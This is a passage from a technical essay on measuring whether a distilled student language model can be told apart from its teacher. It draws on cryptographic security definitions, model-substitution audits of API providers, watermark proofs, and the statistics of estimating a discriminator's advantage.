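$$q\,\varepsilon_1.$$

The proof is a standard one in cryptography, the hybrid argument. Imagine $q+1$ challengers, numbered from 0 to $q$. Challenger $i$ answers the first $i$ prompts with the student and the rest with the teacher, so challenger 0 uses only the teacher and challenger $q$ only the student. Let $h_i$ be the rate at which the adversary says "student" when it faces challenger $i$. Then

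$$r_S - r_T = h_q - h_0 = \sum_{i=1}^{q} (h_i - h_{i-1}).$$

Challengers $i-1$ and $i$ differ only in which model answers prompt $i$, so an adversary with a single prompt could recreate their game. It would produce the other $q-1$ answers with its own copies of the two models, send prompt $i$ to the real challenger, and let the original adversary judge all $q$ answers. Its advantage would be half of $|h_i - h_{i-1}|$, and by assumption this advantage is at most $\varepsilon_1$. Adding up the $q$ steps gives the bound.

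The argument holds only under several conditions. The one-prompt adversary needs copies of both models and enough computation to run them $q-1$ times, so its budget $t$ must be larger than that of the adversary it imitates. Each answer must depend only on its own prompt. If the prompts are random, they must be drawn independently from $P$. If the adversary chooses them, $\varepsilon_1$ must hold for every prompt it might send, including those it picks after reading earlier answers.

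$\varepsilon_1$ is the advantage of the best adversary in the class. A better classifier than the one that achieved 0.098 may exist, so multiplying 0.098 by $q$ does not give an upper bound.

How close the advantage comes to the bound depends on how the models differ. If $\varepsilon_1$ is 0.0005 and $q$ is 100, the bound is 0.05. When the models differ unmistakably on one prompt in 1,000 and nowhere else, the adversary's advantage after 100 random prompts is 0.048, just under the bound. When each answer instead gives the same very faint yes-or-no clue, the advantage is only about 0.004. A guarantee based on the bound has to cover the first case, so limiting the advantage to 0.05 over 1,000 prompts would require showing that no one-prompt adversary's advantage exceeds 0.00005.

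### The two uses of q

Hasan's published tests do not measure this growth. The classifiers label one answer at a time, and the pairwise judge receives one answer from each model to a single prompt. A student that does well in these tests may still be easy to identify from 50 answers.

The notation can obscure this, because Hasan also uses $q$ for the number of teacher answers in the student's training set. That number is the "query budget" in those experiments, which runs from 500 to 4,000, so a budget of 4,000 doesn't mean that the student withstood 4,000 questions from an adversary. Giving an adversary more prompts makes the student easier to detect, whereas training the Qwen student on 4,000 randomly selected prompts instead of 500 raised its mean cosine similarity to the teacher from 0.834 to 0.863.

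### Identity tests with random prompts

Other researchers have built tests that combine many answers to detect whether a company selling access to a language model has substituted a cheaper one. Customers reach the model through an API, an interface that takes prompts and returns text, so they can't see which model is answering. Auditors compare the seller's answers with those of a trusted copy. They usually report a test's power, the probability that it flags a substitute, at a set rate of false alarms on the genuine model. These are the two rates in the formula for the advantage, so a test's advantage is half the difference between its power and its false alarm rate.

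In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) used 25 random Wikipedia snippets as prompts and collected an average of ten continuations per prompt from each of the two models being compared. Their test compares continuations position by position and counts the matches. If the models are the same, continuations should match as often across the two models as within each one. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test had a median power of 77.4% against models with weights rounded to save memory (quantization) or a statistical watermark hidden in their text, which corresponds to an advantage of about 0.36. The test also detected further training more than half the time after only 42 steps, even when the training data was code and the prompts were still Wikipedia snippets.

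They then tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and flagged 11. The result could depend on the prompts. The version of Llama 3.1 8B sold by Fireworks passed on Wikipedia snippets but failed on programming tasks and general instructions. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the same test to unofficial resellers and cautioned that a pass does not guarantee that a service is faithful, because the test covers only the sampled prompts.

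Because a dishonest seller might recognise unusual prompts and send them to the genuine model, Zhu and colleagues used 100 real user requests and asked each only once. For each request they generated 100 answers on their own copy of the model, scored every answer by how predictable its words were to that copy, and noted where the seller's answer ranked among the 100. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely. Zhu and colleagues averaged the test's power over sellers who substitute between none and all of their answers. Against models rounded to 4 bits per weight, the average was between 0.39 and 0.64. Against 8-bit versions of two of the three models it was about 0.05, roughly the false-alarm rate, so 100 requests were far too few to reveal such a small change.

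Gao and colleagues' test flagged one seller's Mistral model every time for a trivial reason, because the seller's software left out the space at the start of each answer. After Zhu and colleagues restored the space, the test's power fell to 0.21.

*API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, systematically allows for permitted differences. Honest sellers choose their own temperatures, system prompts and repetition penalties, so the test raises an alarm only if the answers look stranger than they would under any of 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. Silencing has a similar aim, but Rogaway and Zhang remove individual questions, while this test permits whole versions of a model. The test was designed for sellers who substitute only some answers, which is harder to detect than the substitution in Hasan's game, where one model gives every answer. When a seller replaced 10% of answers from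 one Qwen model with answers from its predecessor, the test's power was 0.33 with 200 short answers and 0.62 with 400.

Allowing for honest variation makes substitutions harder to detect. Under the same rules, the company's adapted versions of the two earlier tests detected none of the 10% substitutions with 200 requests. *API-TAIL* also failed in one case, where the predecessor came from the developer's own platform and the answers were longer. Its power there was 0.00 with both 200 and 400 requests. More answers help only if they contain differences that the permitted configurations wouldn't produce.

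### Identity tests with chosen prompts

Auditors who choose their prompts need far fewer words. According to *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026), the tool LLMmap uses the answers to eight specially written prompts to distinguish 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy.

Ordinary questions can work too. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, asked 165 models for one-word answers to requests such as "name a random number between 1 and 100", in four languages. The models' choices are not very random, and each model favours different answers. With about 120 answers per check, the test at one threshold wrongly rejected 10.6% of genuine models and accepted 10.6% of impostors, which is an advantage of 0.39 on Hasan's scale. With all 40 combinations of question and language, the error rate fell to 7.3%. A student could reproduce its teacher's medical advice perfectly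 and still fail this test because it tends to give different numbers when asked for a random one.

The most sensitive prompts are those where no single answer is clearly the most probable. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for prompts where two first words are tied as the most probable. At a temperature near zero, a model with an exact tie sometimes gives one word and sometimes the other, but the slightest change to its weights breaks the tie and leaves only one. An unchanged model would give the same word ten times in a row with a probability of only 0.2%, so ten one-word answers are nearly conclusive. To find such prompts, they send very short inputs three times each and keep those that produce different answers. They found at least one for 78% of the 131 commercial services they tried.

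Their test asks five of these prompts three times each. It gave a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one about 90% of the time, where chance is 50%. The best competing test that also sees only text and costs the same did so 61% of the time. Their test still reached 87% on models that had undergone a single step of further training.

None of these tests adapts to the suspect model's answers. Chauvin and colleagues choose their prompts by studying the original model, then keep them fixed. An adversary in Hasan's game could prepare in the same way by studying the teacher. A distilled student is usually a smaller network with entirely different weights, which is a far larger change than one training step. There is no reason to expect its leading answers to be nearly tied on the same prompts as the teacher's. A student is therefore unlikely to achieve a small $\varepsilon$ against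 an adversary that can prepare this way and send any prompt.

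## Why the adversaries are bounded

Nearly every student would fail against an adversary that may prepare without limit and send any prompt it likes. A useful claim of indistinguishability therefore has to state which adversaries it covers. Hasan collects them in a class, written $\mathbb{A}(q,t)$, whose members send at most $q$ prompts and stay within a computational budget $t$. The advantage of the class is

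$$\mathrm{Adv}(\mathbb{A}, q, t) = \sup_{\mathcal{A} \in \mathbb{A}(q,t)} \mathrm{Adv}(\mathcal{A}).$$

The term sup stands for supremum, or least upper bound, which is the smallest number that no adversary's advantage exceeds. If the class has a best adversary, the supremum is that adversary's advantage, but some classes have no best member. Suppose each adversary looks for telltale words from its own list, and longer lists give advantages of 0.10, 0.15, 0.175 and so on, halving the distance to 0.20 each time. The supremum is then 0.20, even though no list reaches it.

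Hasan calls the student $(\varepsilon, q, t, \mathbb{A})$-behaviourally indistinguishable from the teacher if the supremum is at most $\varepsilon$. The prompt distribution $P$ is also part of the claim, though the notation omits it.

Because the supremum covers every adversary in a class, a claim of indistinguishability against that class also holds against any smaller class inside it. A student that withstands adversaries allowed 50 prompts also withstands those allowed 5. A student that fails against classifiers that read only the answer also fails against classifiers that may also read the prompt, since they can ignore it. But many claims are not comparable. For example, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.05 with one prompt doesn't imply an $\varepsilon$ of 0.10 with ten prompts, or vice versa.

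### What the computational budget covers

*Non-uniform cracks in the concrete* (Bernstein and Lange, 2013) quotes the classic form of a concrete security definition from Mihir Bellare, Joe Kilian and Phillip Rogaway. It defines a cipher's insecurity as the largest advantage of any adversary that sees a given number of examples and runs for a given time. Time here means the number of steps the adversary's program takes on a fixed model of a computer, plus the program's length.

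Hasan's $t$ is a looser quantity that includes the classifier's architecture, its training procedure, the number of passes through the training examples, and the effort spent on optimisation and evaluation. Because $t$ is a list of settings rather than a single number, two budgets may have no clear order. Nobody can say in general whether a large classifier trained for one pass has a larger budget than a small one trained for ten. Anyone who states a claim in Hasan's terms has to list every setting.

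A bigger budget can never lower the advantage of the class, since it still allows everything the smaller budget allowed. But a particular adversary can do worse with a bigger budget. Hasan trained two classifiers, and on the distilled Qwen student the larger one, RoBERTa, was right 55.3% of the time, compared with 59.8% for the smaller DistilBERT.

### Without limits, only an exact copy passes

If both models decode deterministically, giving one fixed answer per prompt, an adversary that knows a single prompt on which they differ wins every game with one query. Its advantage is 1/2, the maximum, and lowering $q$ does not reduce it.

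Limiting computation while leaving $q$ unlimited doesn't work either. Let the models sample their answers at an ordinary temperature, and let some feature appear on one prompt at rates that differ by $\delta$. An adversary that knows the two rates can send the prompt $n$ times, count how often the feature appears, and name the model whose rate is nearer. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an observed frequency strays from the true rate, it errs with probability at most

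$$e^{-n\delta^2/2}.$$

If the rates differ by a single percentage point, 100,000 repetitions bring the error below 0.7%. The adversary does nothing more demanding than counting.

If $q$ and $t$ were unlimited and the adversary could choose its prompts, a student would qualify for an $\varepsilon$ below 1/2 only if its answers had exactly the same distribution as the teacher's on every prompt. (With random prompts, the two models could still differ on prompts that $P$ never produces.) This standard couldn't rank students, because a student that differs from its teacher by one word on a single prompt could do as badly as one that answers every prompt with gibberish.

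### A smaller student can meet a bounded demand

Another, more constructive reason to limit the adversaries is that a distilled student is smaller than its teacher. In Hasan's Qwen pair, the teacher has about 3 billion weights and the student 0.5 billion. In the Llama pair, the teacher has about 3 billion and the student 1 billion. The student cannot store everything the teacher stores, but it may not need to if the adversaries cannot detect what is missing.

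As an extreme example, suppose the teacher, when asked for a string of random digits, computes them from the prompt with a pseudorandom function and a secret key. The student doesn't have the key and picks digits at random. If each prompt occurs only once, an adversary with ordinary computing power cannot tell the two apart. An adversary with unlimited power can try every possible key, see whether one reproduces the digits, and win almost every game, so the student would need the key to fool it.

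Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, prove something similar for text in general. They start from a source of documents and a model trained to predict the next token in them. Their adversaries, which they call distinguishers, read the beginning of a real document and a window of $k$ tokens that follows it, and output 0 or 1. The window holds either the document's own continuation or one that the model generated. Let $r_M$ be the rate at which a distinguisher outputs 1 on the model's continuations and $r_D$ the rate on real ones, both averaged over documents and over every position where a window can start. Its advantage is

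$$a = r_M - r_D.$$

This runs from 0 to 1 (a distinguisher with a negative value can swap its outputs to make it positive), so it is twice the advantage on Hasan's scale.

### From a distinguisher to a lower loss

We can use any distinguisher with an advantage to improve the model it detects. We make the continuations on which it outputs 1 less likely by multiplying their probabilities by $e^{-a}$, then rescaling all the probabilities to sum to 1.

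Suppose a distinguisher flags 30% of the model's continuations and 10% of the real ones, so $a = 0.2$. Multiplying the probability of each flagged continuation by 0.82 and then rescaling lowers the model's rate of flagged continuations from 30% to 26%, which is closer to the real rate of 10%.

This also lowers the loss, the average of $-\log$ of the probability that the model gives to real text. For one window the calculation is short. Before rescaling, the probabilities add up to

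$$Z = 1 - r_M(1 - e^{-a}).$$

Dividing by $Z$ raises the log-probability of every real continuation by $-\log Z$, while the multiplication lowers it by $a$ for the fraction $r_D$ that the distinguisher flags. On average the gain is

$$-\log Z - a\,r_D \;\ge\; r_M(1 - e^{-a}) - a\,r_D \;\ge\; a(r_M - r_D) - \tfrac{a^2}{2} r_M \;\ge\; \tfrac{a^2}{2}.$$

In the example the gain is 0.036, above the guaranteed 0.02.

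A whole document is harder, because its windows overlap and one can't reweight them all at once. Reweighting only the best single window would gain too little. Cao and Vempala therefore reweight every $k$-th window, starting from whichever of the $k$ possible offsets helps most. The loss per token then falls by at least

$$\frac{a^2}{4k}.$$

With $a = 0.2$ and windows of 50 tokens, the guaranteed cut in loss is 0.0002 per token. Developers watching a training curve could easily miss a change that small, so the loss can seem to have levelled off while a simple program can still detect a difference between student and teacher.

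### The theorem and its reach

The argument requires the improved model to be a network too, and not much larger than the old one. Cao and Vempala work with recurrent networks, which read text one token at a time and carry a fixed set of numbers forward as memory. The improved network contains the old one and the distinguisher, and it must try out possible continuations without losing its place in the text. Using two copies of the old network would allow this but would double the size at every improvement. Cao and Vempala copy only the memory, so each improvement adds relatively few nodes.

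It follows that if the best network of some size is distinguishable, a slightly larger network has a noticeably lower loss. Equivalently, if moving to the slightly larger size lowers the smallest achievable loss by less than $\varepsilon^2/4k$, then no distinguisher within the limits has an advantage above $\varepsilon$ against the smaller network. This bounds the advantage without requiring a search for distinguishers.

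A network that guesses uniformly among $V$ possible tokens has a loss of $\log V$, and no loss can be negative, so the loss can fall by $\varepsilon^2/4k$ at most $4k \log V/\varepsilon^2$ times. Developers who pick at random from ten times that many sizes have at least a 90% chance of picking one where the next size does not lower the loss by that much.

This gives their Theorem 1. Fix an $\varepsilon$, a window $k$, and limits on the distinguisher's size, $\ell$, and running time. With probability at least 0.9, trying two network sizes and minimising the next-token loss produces a model against which every recurrent distinguisher within those limits has an advantage of at most $\varepsilon$. For a fixed vocabulary, the model's size is

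$$O\!\left(\frac{k^2}{\varepsilon^4}(\ell + k)\right).$$

The bound doesn't depend on how complicated the source of the documents is. If the source is a teacher, the sufficient student size depends on the adversaries, not on the size of the teacher. However, Cao and Vempala do not discuss distillation, and Hasan does not cite them. Applying the theorem to a teacher's answers is therefore an extension of their result, and several things weaken the argument for it.

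The theorem is about recurrent networks, but Hasan's models are transformers. It also assumes that training finds the lowest loss any network of the given size can reach, which no practical method guarantees. Hasan's training didn't search among all such networks, because it froze the students' original weights and adjusted only a small set of added ones, a technique called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). The loss in the theorem is an average over the whole source, while Hasan's students learned from 4,000 answers. Cao and Vempala leave open how many samples would be enough.

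Averaging over positions also makes it harder to exclude a distinguisher that succeeds only at the start of an answer. Hasan's adversaries judge an answer from its first word. Suppose the prompt and answer total 500 tokens, and a distinguisher is always right about a window at the start of the answer but has no advantage elsewhere. Its advantage in Cao and Vempala's sense is 1/500, or 0.002. Excluding it would require $\varepsilon$ below 0.002, and the size bound grows with $1/\varepsilon^4$.

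With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, $k = 50$ and distinguishers of 1,000 nodes, the bound is about 1.6 billion nodes times an unspecified constant, so it gives no assurance about a student with half a billion weights.

Running time is worse still, because the improved network goes through every possible continuation of $k$ tokens, and their number grows exponentially with $k$. Cao and Vempala think this is probably unavoidable for some texts. For example, if each document is a large number followed by its prime factors, a small distinguisher can check the factors by multiplying them, but nobody knows a fast way to find them. A teacher's answers should be easier to generate, because the teacher produced them one token at a time, but the student may lack the time or capacity to do the same.

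What survives is a point of principle, which a comparison with unlimited distinguishers makes clearer. Let $g$ be the amount per token by which a model's loss exceeds the lowest possible value. Cao and Vempala show that every distinguisher with a window of $k$ tokens, however large, has an advantage of at most

$$\sqrt{kg/2}.$$

To keep every distinguisher's advantage at or below 0.2 in this way with windows of 50 tokens, a student would have to come within 0.0016 of the lowest possible loss, which a much smaller model may be unable to do. Under Theorem 1, the student's loss may remain well above the minimum, as it does for the student that makes up random digits, if no small distinguisher could help reduce it.

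### Programs that nobody could write

The supremum ranges over every program that fits the budget, including programs that nobody knows. A limit on running time doesn't exclude a program that already contains a prompt on which the student and teacher differ, along with the teacher's reply. Such a program sends the prompt and compares the reply it gets with the stored one, which takes well under a second. If the adversary may choose its prompt and the models decode deterministically, a program like this exists for every student that isn't an exact copy of its teacher, so the class advantage is 1/2 even for very small $q$ and $t$.

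Cryptographers met this difficulty with hash functions, which condense a text of any length into a short string of, say, 256 bits. A good hash function should be collision-resistant, meaning that finding two texts with the same hash is infeasible. There are more texts than hashes, so collisions must exist, and for any collision there is a short, fast program that prints it. Rogaway (2007) therefore concludes in *Formalizing Human Ignorance* that collision resistance has to mean that there is "no efficient algorithm known to man" for finding a collision, rather than that no such algorithm exists. Mathematical definitions don't normally cover what people know.

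The traditional solution is to replace the single hash function with a large family and draw a member at random after the adversary is fixed, so that the adversary can't have stored a collision for it. Rogaway finds this artificial, since the designers of real hash functions publish one function and never drew it at random from anything. The approach would not work in distillation, because an adversary that has stored the teacher's answers would recognise a student trained after the adversary was fixed as easily as one trained before.

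Rogaway's own remedy keeps the definition and changes what theorems claim. Theorems usually say "if there is an attack on the protocol, then there is a program that finds collisions", which is worthless because such a program always exists. He instead writes out a procedure that turns the attack into the program. For a scheme that signs a document by signing its hash, the procedure runs any given forger, records the documents the forger requests signatures for, and checks whether the document in its forgery has the same hash as one of them. If so, the two documents are a collision. If not, the forger has broken the underlying signature method. Anyone who knows how to forge therefore knows how to do one of two things people believe infeasible.

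The hybrid argument already has this form, since it builds a one-prompt adversary from one that needs $q$ answers. But this remedy applies only to statements that link one attack to another. Hasan's central claim is about one student and one teacher, and it does not reduce to another problem.

### The cost of finding the attack

Bernstein and Lange show that the problem extends far beyond hash functions. Concrete security counts the work needed to run an attack but not the work needed to find it. Their main example is AES-128, a standard cipher with 128-bit keys, which cryptographers expect to withstand any attack that takes far fewer than $2^{128}$ steps.

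A program with a sorted table of all $2^{128}$ keys and their outputs would find a key with one lookup. Bellare, Kilian and Rogaway's first version of the definition, from 1994, allowed such a program. They later excluded it by adding the program's length to its running time. Bernstein and Lange point out that smaller tables still work under the revised definition. With $2^{43}$ tables of $2^{43}$ entries each, a program finds an AES key with high probability in roughly $2^{86}$ steps. Computing the tables takes about $2^{128}$ steps, so no real attacker gains anything, and Bernstein and Lange stress that users have nothing to worry about. But the standard definition doesn't count the steps spent computing the tables, so AES-128 is much weaker under it than its reputation suggests.

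Another of their attacks is closer to what a text classifier does. It takes two outputs of the cipher, appends a fixed string, hashes the result and returns the first bit. For most strings, this bit barely helps distinguish AES output from random data. But among the $2^{192}$ strings of 192 bits, one presumably makes the bit 1 slightly more often for AES than for random data, by chance. Finding that string would take far more computation than anyone could perform.

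The same trick works on language models. Hasan's suite has 5,000 prompts. Suppose each model gives one fixed answer to each prompt, and the two models' answers always differ. An adversary can append a fixed string to each answer, hash the result, and output "student" if the first bit is 1. For a typical string, the rates $r_S$ and $r_T$ differ by about 0.01 by chance. A computer can easily try a million strings, and the best should give a difference of about 0.05, which is an advantage of 0.025. The resulting adversary has learned nothing about either model and would do no better than guessing on new prompts.

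Bernstein and Lange argue against ignoring the computation needed to find an attack, even as a precaution, because users have limited budgets and choose between systems. Their example is DSA, a signature scheme whose security depends on the sizes of two numbers. They describe a user whose budget barely covers the usual sizes. Under the standard definition, one number looks dangerously small because the definition counts an attack that nobody could prepare. The user enlarges that number, has to shrink the other to stay within budget, and ends up with less real security. Similarly, a firm choosing between two students would get no help from a definition that gave both the same bad score because of adversaries that nobody could build.

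### Remedies, and why they fall short for language models

Bernstein and Lange recommend two of the several repairs to the definition that they examine. The first is to measure an attack by the area of the chip multiplied by the time it runs. Large tables take up area, so the table attack again measures about $2^{128}$. The second is to require that someone could produce the attack. They limit the size and computing resources of a program that prints the attack, and take the largest success rate over all attacks that such programs print. This excludes the clever tables because, as far as anyone knows, no program within those limits can print them.

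They reject two other ideas. Counting logic gates instead of steps leaves the table attacks nearly as easy as before. Requiring one attack to work against a whole family of ciphers rules out the stored tables, but people use AES itself, not a family of variants, so the definition would no longer apply to any cipher in use. They also doubt Rogaway's approach, because he never defines what it means to give a procedure explicitly. A proof could list every pair of possible texts, each with a program that prints the pair, and one of those programs would print a genuine collision. Such a proof would be absurdly long, but it would give every program explicitly and could "prove" the security of schemes that anyone can break.

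Hasan's reading of $t$ partly satisfies the second recommendation, since it includes the effort of training a classifier as well as running it. However, it counts no training effort for a program that only compares a reply with a stored sentence, because that program needs no training.

Counting storage and preparation towards the adversary's limit also restricts it much less here than in cryptography. For each of the 5,000 prompts, an adversary can store a 4-byte code for the prompt and a 2-byte fingerprint of the teacher's answer. The table takes up 30 kilobytes, far less than the storage needed for DistilBERT's tens of millions of weights. If the teacher's answers are fixed, the adversary recognises the teacher every time and mistakes a different answer for the teacher's about once in 65,000 cases. Preparing the table takes 5,000 queries to the teacher, roughly as many as Hasan used for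 the training and test answers.

The cipher is much harder to attack because each game uses a new secret key, which an adversary can't study in advance. In Hasan's game, only the coin, the prompts and the sampling are new each time. The teacher and the student stay the same, so an adversary who has used them before can apply what they learned. The adversary class therefore has to specify what the adversary knows about the two models when the game begins, as well as limits on queries and computation.

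### What the adversary knows beforehand

Hasan's definition allows adversaries to be bounded by the information they have, because $\mathbb{A}$ can be any class. The preprint stresses that results depend on this information, and it sorts the tested adversaries by what they see when they guess: the prompt, the answer, both, an embedding, a policy label, or a pair of answers. None of them has a copy of the teacher to consult.

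An invented example shows how much this matters. Prompts are drawn at random from $P$, both models decode deterministically, and the adversary sees one answer. The student's answer differs from the teacher's by at least one word on 80% of prompts. The teacher opens with "Certainly" in 30% of its answers and the student in 20%. One prompt in ten is a problem whose answer the adversary can check, and the teacher solves 80% of these and the student 60%.

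| What the adversary has | Its rule | Games won | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither labelled answers nor a copy | "student" after a wrong solution, "teacher" after a right one, otherwise guess | 51% | 0.01 |
| Labelled answers from both models | "teacher" after "Certainly", otherwise "student" | 55% | 0.05 |
| Its own copy of the teacher | "teacher" if the copy gives the same answer, otherwise "student" | 90% | 0.40 |

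If these are the best adversaries of each kind, the student meets an $\varepsilon$ of 0.10 in the first two cases and misses it by a wide margin in the third. The models, the prompts and the number of queries are the same in all three cases.

An adversary with neither labelled answers nor a copy has only general knowledge, such as that small models make more mistakes, so it cannot know which model says "Certainly" more often.

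With 100 labelled answers from each model, the adversary will find the right direction for this habit about 95% of the time. The labelled answers must come from prompts that will not appear in the game, or the adversary can look up the answers.

The adversary with a copy of the teacher has seen no answers from the student beforehand. It runs the prompt through the copy and compares the result with the answer it was given, which takes almost no computation. The teacher always matches and the student matches on 20% of prompts, so the advantage is 0.4. If the teacher's own answers vary a little from run to run, because of the hardware or some remaining randomness, the test gets weaker but still works. For example, if the teacher repeated itself exactly only 70% of the time and the student still matched 20% of the time, the advantage would be 0.25. At higher temperatures exact matches become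 rare, and the adversary would need a statistical comparison, like the one Zhu and colleagues make with 100 answers from their own copy of the model.

More prompts help both kinds of adversary. With ten independent prompts, an adversary with labelled answers gains an advantage of about 0.15 just by counting the "Certainly" openings, so the student no longer meets an $\varepsilon$ of 0.10 against such adversaries. With the same ten prompts, an adversary with a copy can be practically certain of its answer.

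The adversary's knowledge is awkward to write into the definition, for the reason Rogaway gives. A program that links "Certainly" with the teacher is the same program whether its author studied a thousand labelled answers or made a lucky guess, and the supremum includes it either way. Hasan's use of an absolute value makes this worse, because a rule that does worse than chance also counts as having an advantage. Someone who knows nothing about the models and links "Certainly" with the *student* wins 45% of games, for an advantage of 0.05, but couldn't say whether the rule was better or worse than chance.

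A workable repair, in the spirit of Bernstein and Lange, is to apply the limits to the procedure that prepares the adversary. The evaluator states what the procedure receives, such as 1,000 labelled answers from each model or permission to query the teacher, and how much computation it may use. The score is then the procedure's average success rate minus 1/2, without the absolute value, so that lucky and unlucky rules cancel out. Someone could still build into the procedure a fact that distinguishes the two models. Requiring the same procedure to work on many pairs of teachers and students could prevent this, but the result would no longer be about one particular student, which is the objection Bernstein and Lange raise against families of ciphers. The problem is smaller for an adversary that someone has built, because its makers can report what they used. Hasan's classifiers were trained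 with the same standard recipe on the Qwen and Llama pairs, which leaves little room for stored facts of this kind.

Which case applies depends on whom the adversary represents. A person who meets the student for the first time has neither labelled answers nor a copy of the teacher. A customer whose supplier quietly replaces the teacher with the student may have months of saved answers from the teacher but none known to come from the student. Anyone who can still query the teacher effectively has a copy of it, even without its weights. Both of Hasan's teachers are free to download, so the strongest of these adversaries is easy to build for them.

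## Estimating the ideal advantage from a finite set of adversaries

An evaluator who has stated an adversary class still has to find out how large an advantage its members can have. Cryptographers usually bound this advantage from above with a proof by reduction. They show how to convert any adversary with more than a tiny advantage into a program that solves a problem experts believe is infeasible. If the experts are right, no feasible adversary has such an advantage, including adversaries nobody has thought of.

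Nobody has such a proof for a distilled student. A reduction needs a hard problem that the adversary would have to solve to tell the models apart. In encryption, a random secret key creates that problem, but a student has no key. It differs from its teacher because it is a smaller network trained on a few thousand answers, and there is no reason to think the resulting differences are hard to find. Cao and Vempala's theorem comes closest to an upper bound, but its assumptions don't hold for Hasan's students.

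### How a secret key makes a proof possible

Some language models do come with a proof of indistinguishability. A watermark is a hidden pattern in a model's text that the holder of a secret key can detect. Wang and Shang (2025) study undetectable watermarks in *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata*. If a watermark is undetectable, no efficient adversary without the key can tell the watermarked model from the original, even after many queries.

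An ordinary sampling program picks each token using random numbers, while a watermarking program uses numbers computed from the key. If an adversary could tell watermarked text from ordinary text, anyone could test whether a stream of numbers was random or computed from the key by generating text with those numbers and giving it to the adversary. So if it is infeasible to tell the key's numbers from random ones, it is also infeasible to detect the watermark.

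According to Wang and Shang, earlier undetectable schemes all rely on pseudorandom functions. Theirs instead generates the numbers with a small random machine whose output nobody can efficiently learn to predict if a problem called sparse learning parity with noise is hard. Their proof covers this theoretical construction, but not the faster scheme they built for practical use and tested on Llama and Mistral models.

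The watermarked model has the same weights as the original and computes the same probabilities. It differs only in its source of randomness, which somebody designed to be hard to recognise. A student computes different probabilities from its teacher, and nobody designed that difference, so an evaluator has to build adversaries and count how often they win.

### From labelled answers to an estimate

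Hasan kept 1,000 of the suite's 5,000 prompts out of the student's training. The teacher and the student each answer all $m$ held-out prompts, which gives $2m$ answers with known authors. A discriminator $D$, a classifier that has learned from other labelled answers, reads a prompt with one answer and outputs 0 for "teacher" or 1 for "student". Its accuracy is the share of correct verdicts:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{Acc}}(D) = \frac{1}{2m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big[\mathbf{1}\{D(x_i, T(x_i)) = 0\} + \mathbf{1}\{D(x_i, S(x_i)) = 1\}\Big],$$

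where $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. The hat marks a quantity measured on a sample. The empirical advantage is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{Adv}}(D) = \left|\widehat{\mathrm{Acc}}(D) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|,$$

and for a set $\widehat{\mathbb{A}}$ of several discriminators, Hasan defines it as the largest value that any of them achieves.

If the discriminator trains on answers to the 4,000 prompts used to train the student, it may miss cues that would help it on new prompts, because the student may imitate its teacher better on prompts it has already seen. Training the discriminator on answers to some of the 1,000 held-out prompts leaves fewer prompts for the test.

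As a check for leaks, Hasan includes discriminators that see only the prompt, and expects them to score near chance. On a correctly built test set they score exactly 1/2, because each prompt occurs once with each label, and a classifier that gives it the same verdict both times is right once and wrong once. Any other score means that the pairing is broken. A score of 1/2 doesn't rule out every leak, though. The suite contains groups of paraphrased prompts, and if one paraphrase is in the discriminator's training set and another is in the test set, the discriminator may recognise an answer that is nearly the same as one it saw in training.

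### Why a low result proves little

Every tested discriminator that keeps to the stated budgets belongs to the adversary class, so the best of them cannot have a larger true advantage than the class as a whole:

$$\max_{D \in \widehat{\mathbb{A}}} \mathrm{Adv}(D) \;\le\; \sup_{\mathcal{A} \in \mathbb{A}(q,t)} \mathrm{Adv}(\mathcal{A}).$$

If one discriminator has a true advantage of 0.10, the student fails the definition for every $\varepsilon$ below 0.10, however other discriminators perform. But if the best discriminator tested has a true advantage of 0.01, the supremum over all allowed adversaries may be 0.01 or much higher, such as 0.5.

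Evaluators who find a low advantage are in the same position as cryptographers before 1982, who trusted a scheme because clever people had failed to break it. Hasan accepts this limitation and describes the results as evidence about the adversaries tested.

The inequality holds for true advantages, which are averages over all the prompts and answers that could have occurred. An estimate from a finite test can be above or below the true value, and can exceed the supremum by chance.

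### Sampling error

Suppose a discriminator labels 1,200 of 2,000 answers correctly, an empirical advantage of 0.10. If its verdicts are independent of each other, the standard error of its accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{2000}} \approx 0.011,$$

and a 95% confidence interval extends about twice that far in each direction. The advantage is therefore 0.10 plus or minus about 0.02. Halving the margin takes four times as many answers. For a single category of prompts the margin is much wider. Robustness perturbations make up 300 of the 5,000 prompts, so there are about 60 of them in the held-out set, and the margin on their 120 answers is about 0.09.

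The verdicts are not independent, because each prompt supplies two of them. On prompts that expose the difference between the models, the discriminator tends to be right about both answers. In the extreme case, it is right about both answers to 60% of the prompts and wrong about both for the rest. The test then contains only 1,000 independent results, and the margin rises from 0.02 to 0.03. Dependence can also reduce the margin. If the discriminator is right about both answers to 20% of the prompts and exactly one answer to each of the others, its accuracy is still 60%, but the margin falls to 0.012. If the student is a perfect copy and both models decode deterministically, their answers are identical, so the discriminator is always right about exactly one of them and its empirical advantage is zero, with no sampling error.

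The evaluator can allow for all these cases by scoring each prompt by the share of its two answers that the discriminator labelled correctly (0, 1/2 or 1), and computing the standard error from the spread of the 1,000 scores. If the test contains several paraphrases of a prompt, or several sampled answers to it, the evaluator should treat the whole group as one unit. Ten answers to each of 100 prompts give less information about the prompt distribution than one answer to each of 1,000 prompts.

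An interval of this kind applies to one trained discriminator. Retraining the same network from a different random start produces another adversary with its own true advantage, and the two advantages can differ by much more than the interval's width. Hasan trains each discriminator three times and reports the mean and spread of its accuracy, but the preprint leaves confidence intervals to future work.

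### Errors that raise the estimate

The absolute value turns every error into a positive number. A discriminator that tosses a coin for each of 400 answers has a true advantage of zero. Its accuracy will usually miss 1/2 by a little, and the average miss is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}} \times \frac{0.5}{\sqrt{400}} \approx 0.02.$$

An evaluator who reports the absolute value will therefore credit it with an average advantage of about 0.02, or 0.009 with 2,000 answers. The bias is negligible once the true advantage is several standard errors from zero, so it matters most for the students that imitate best.

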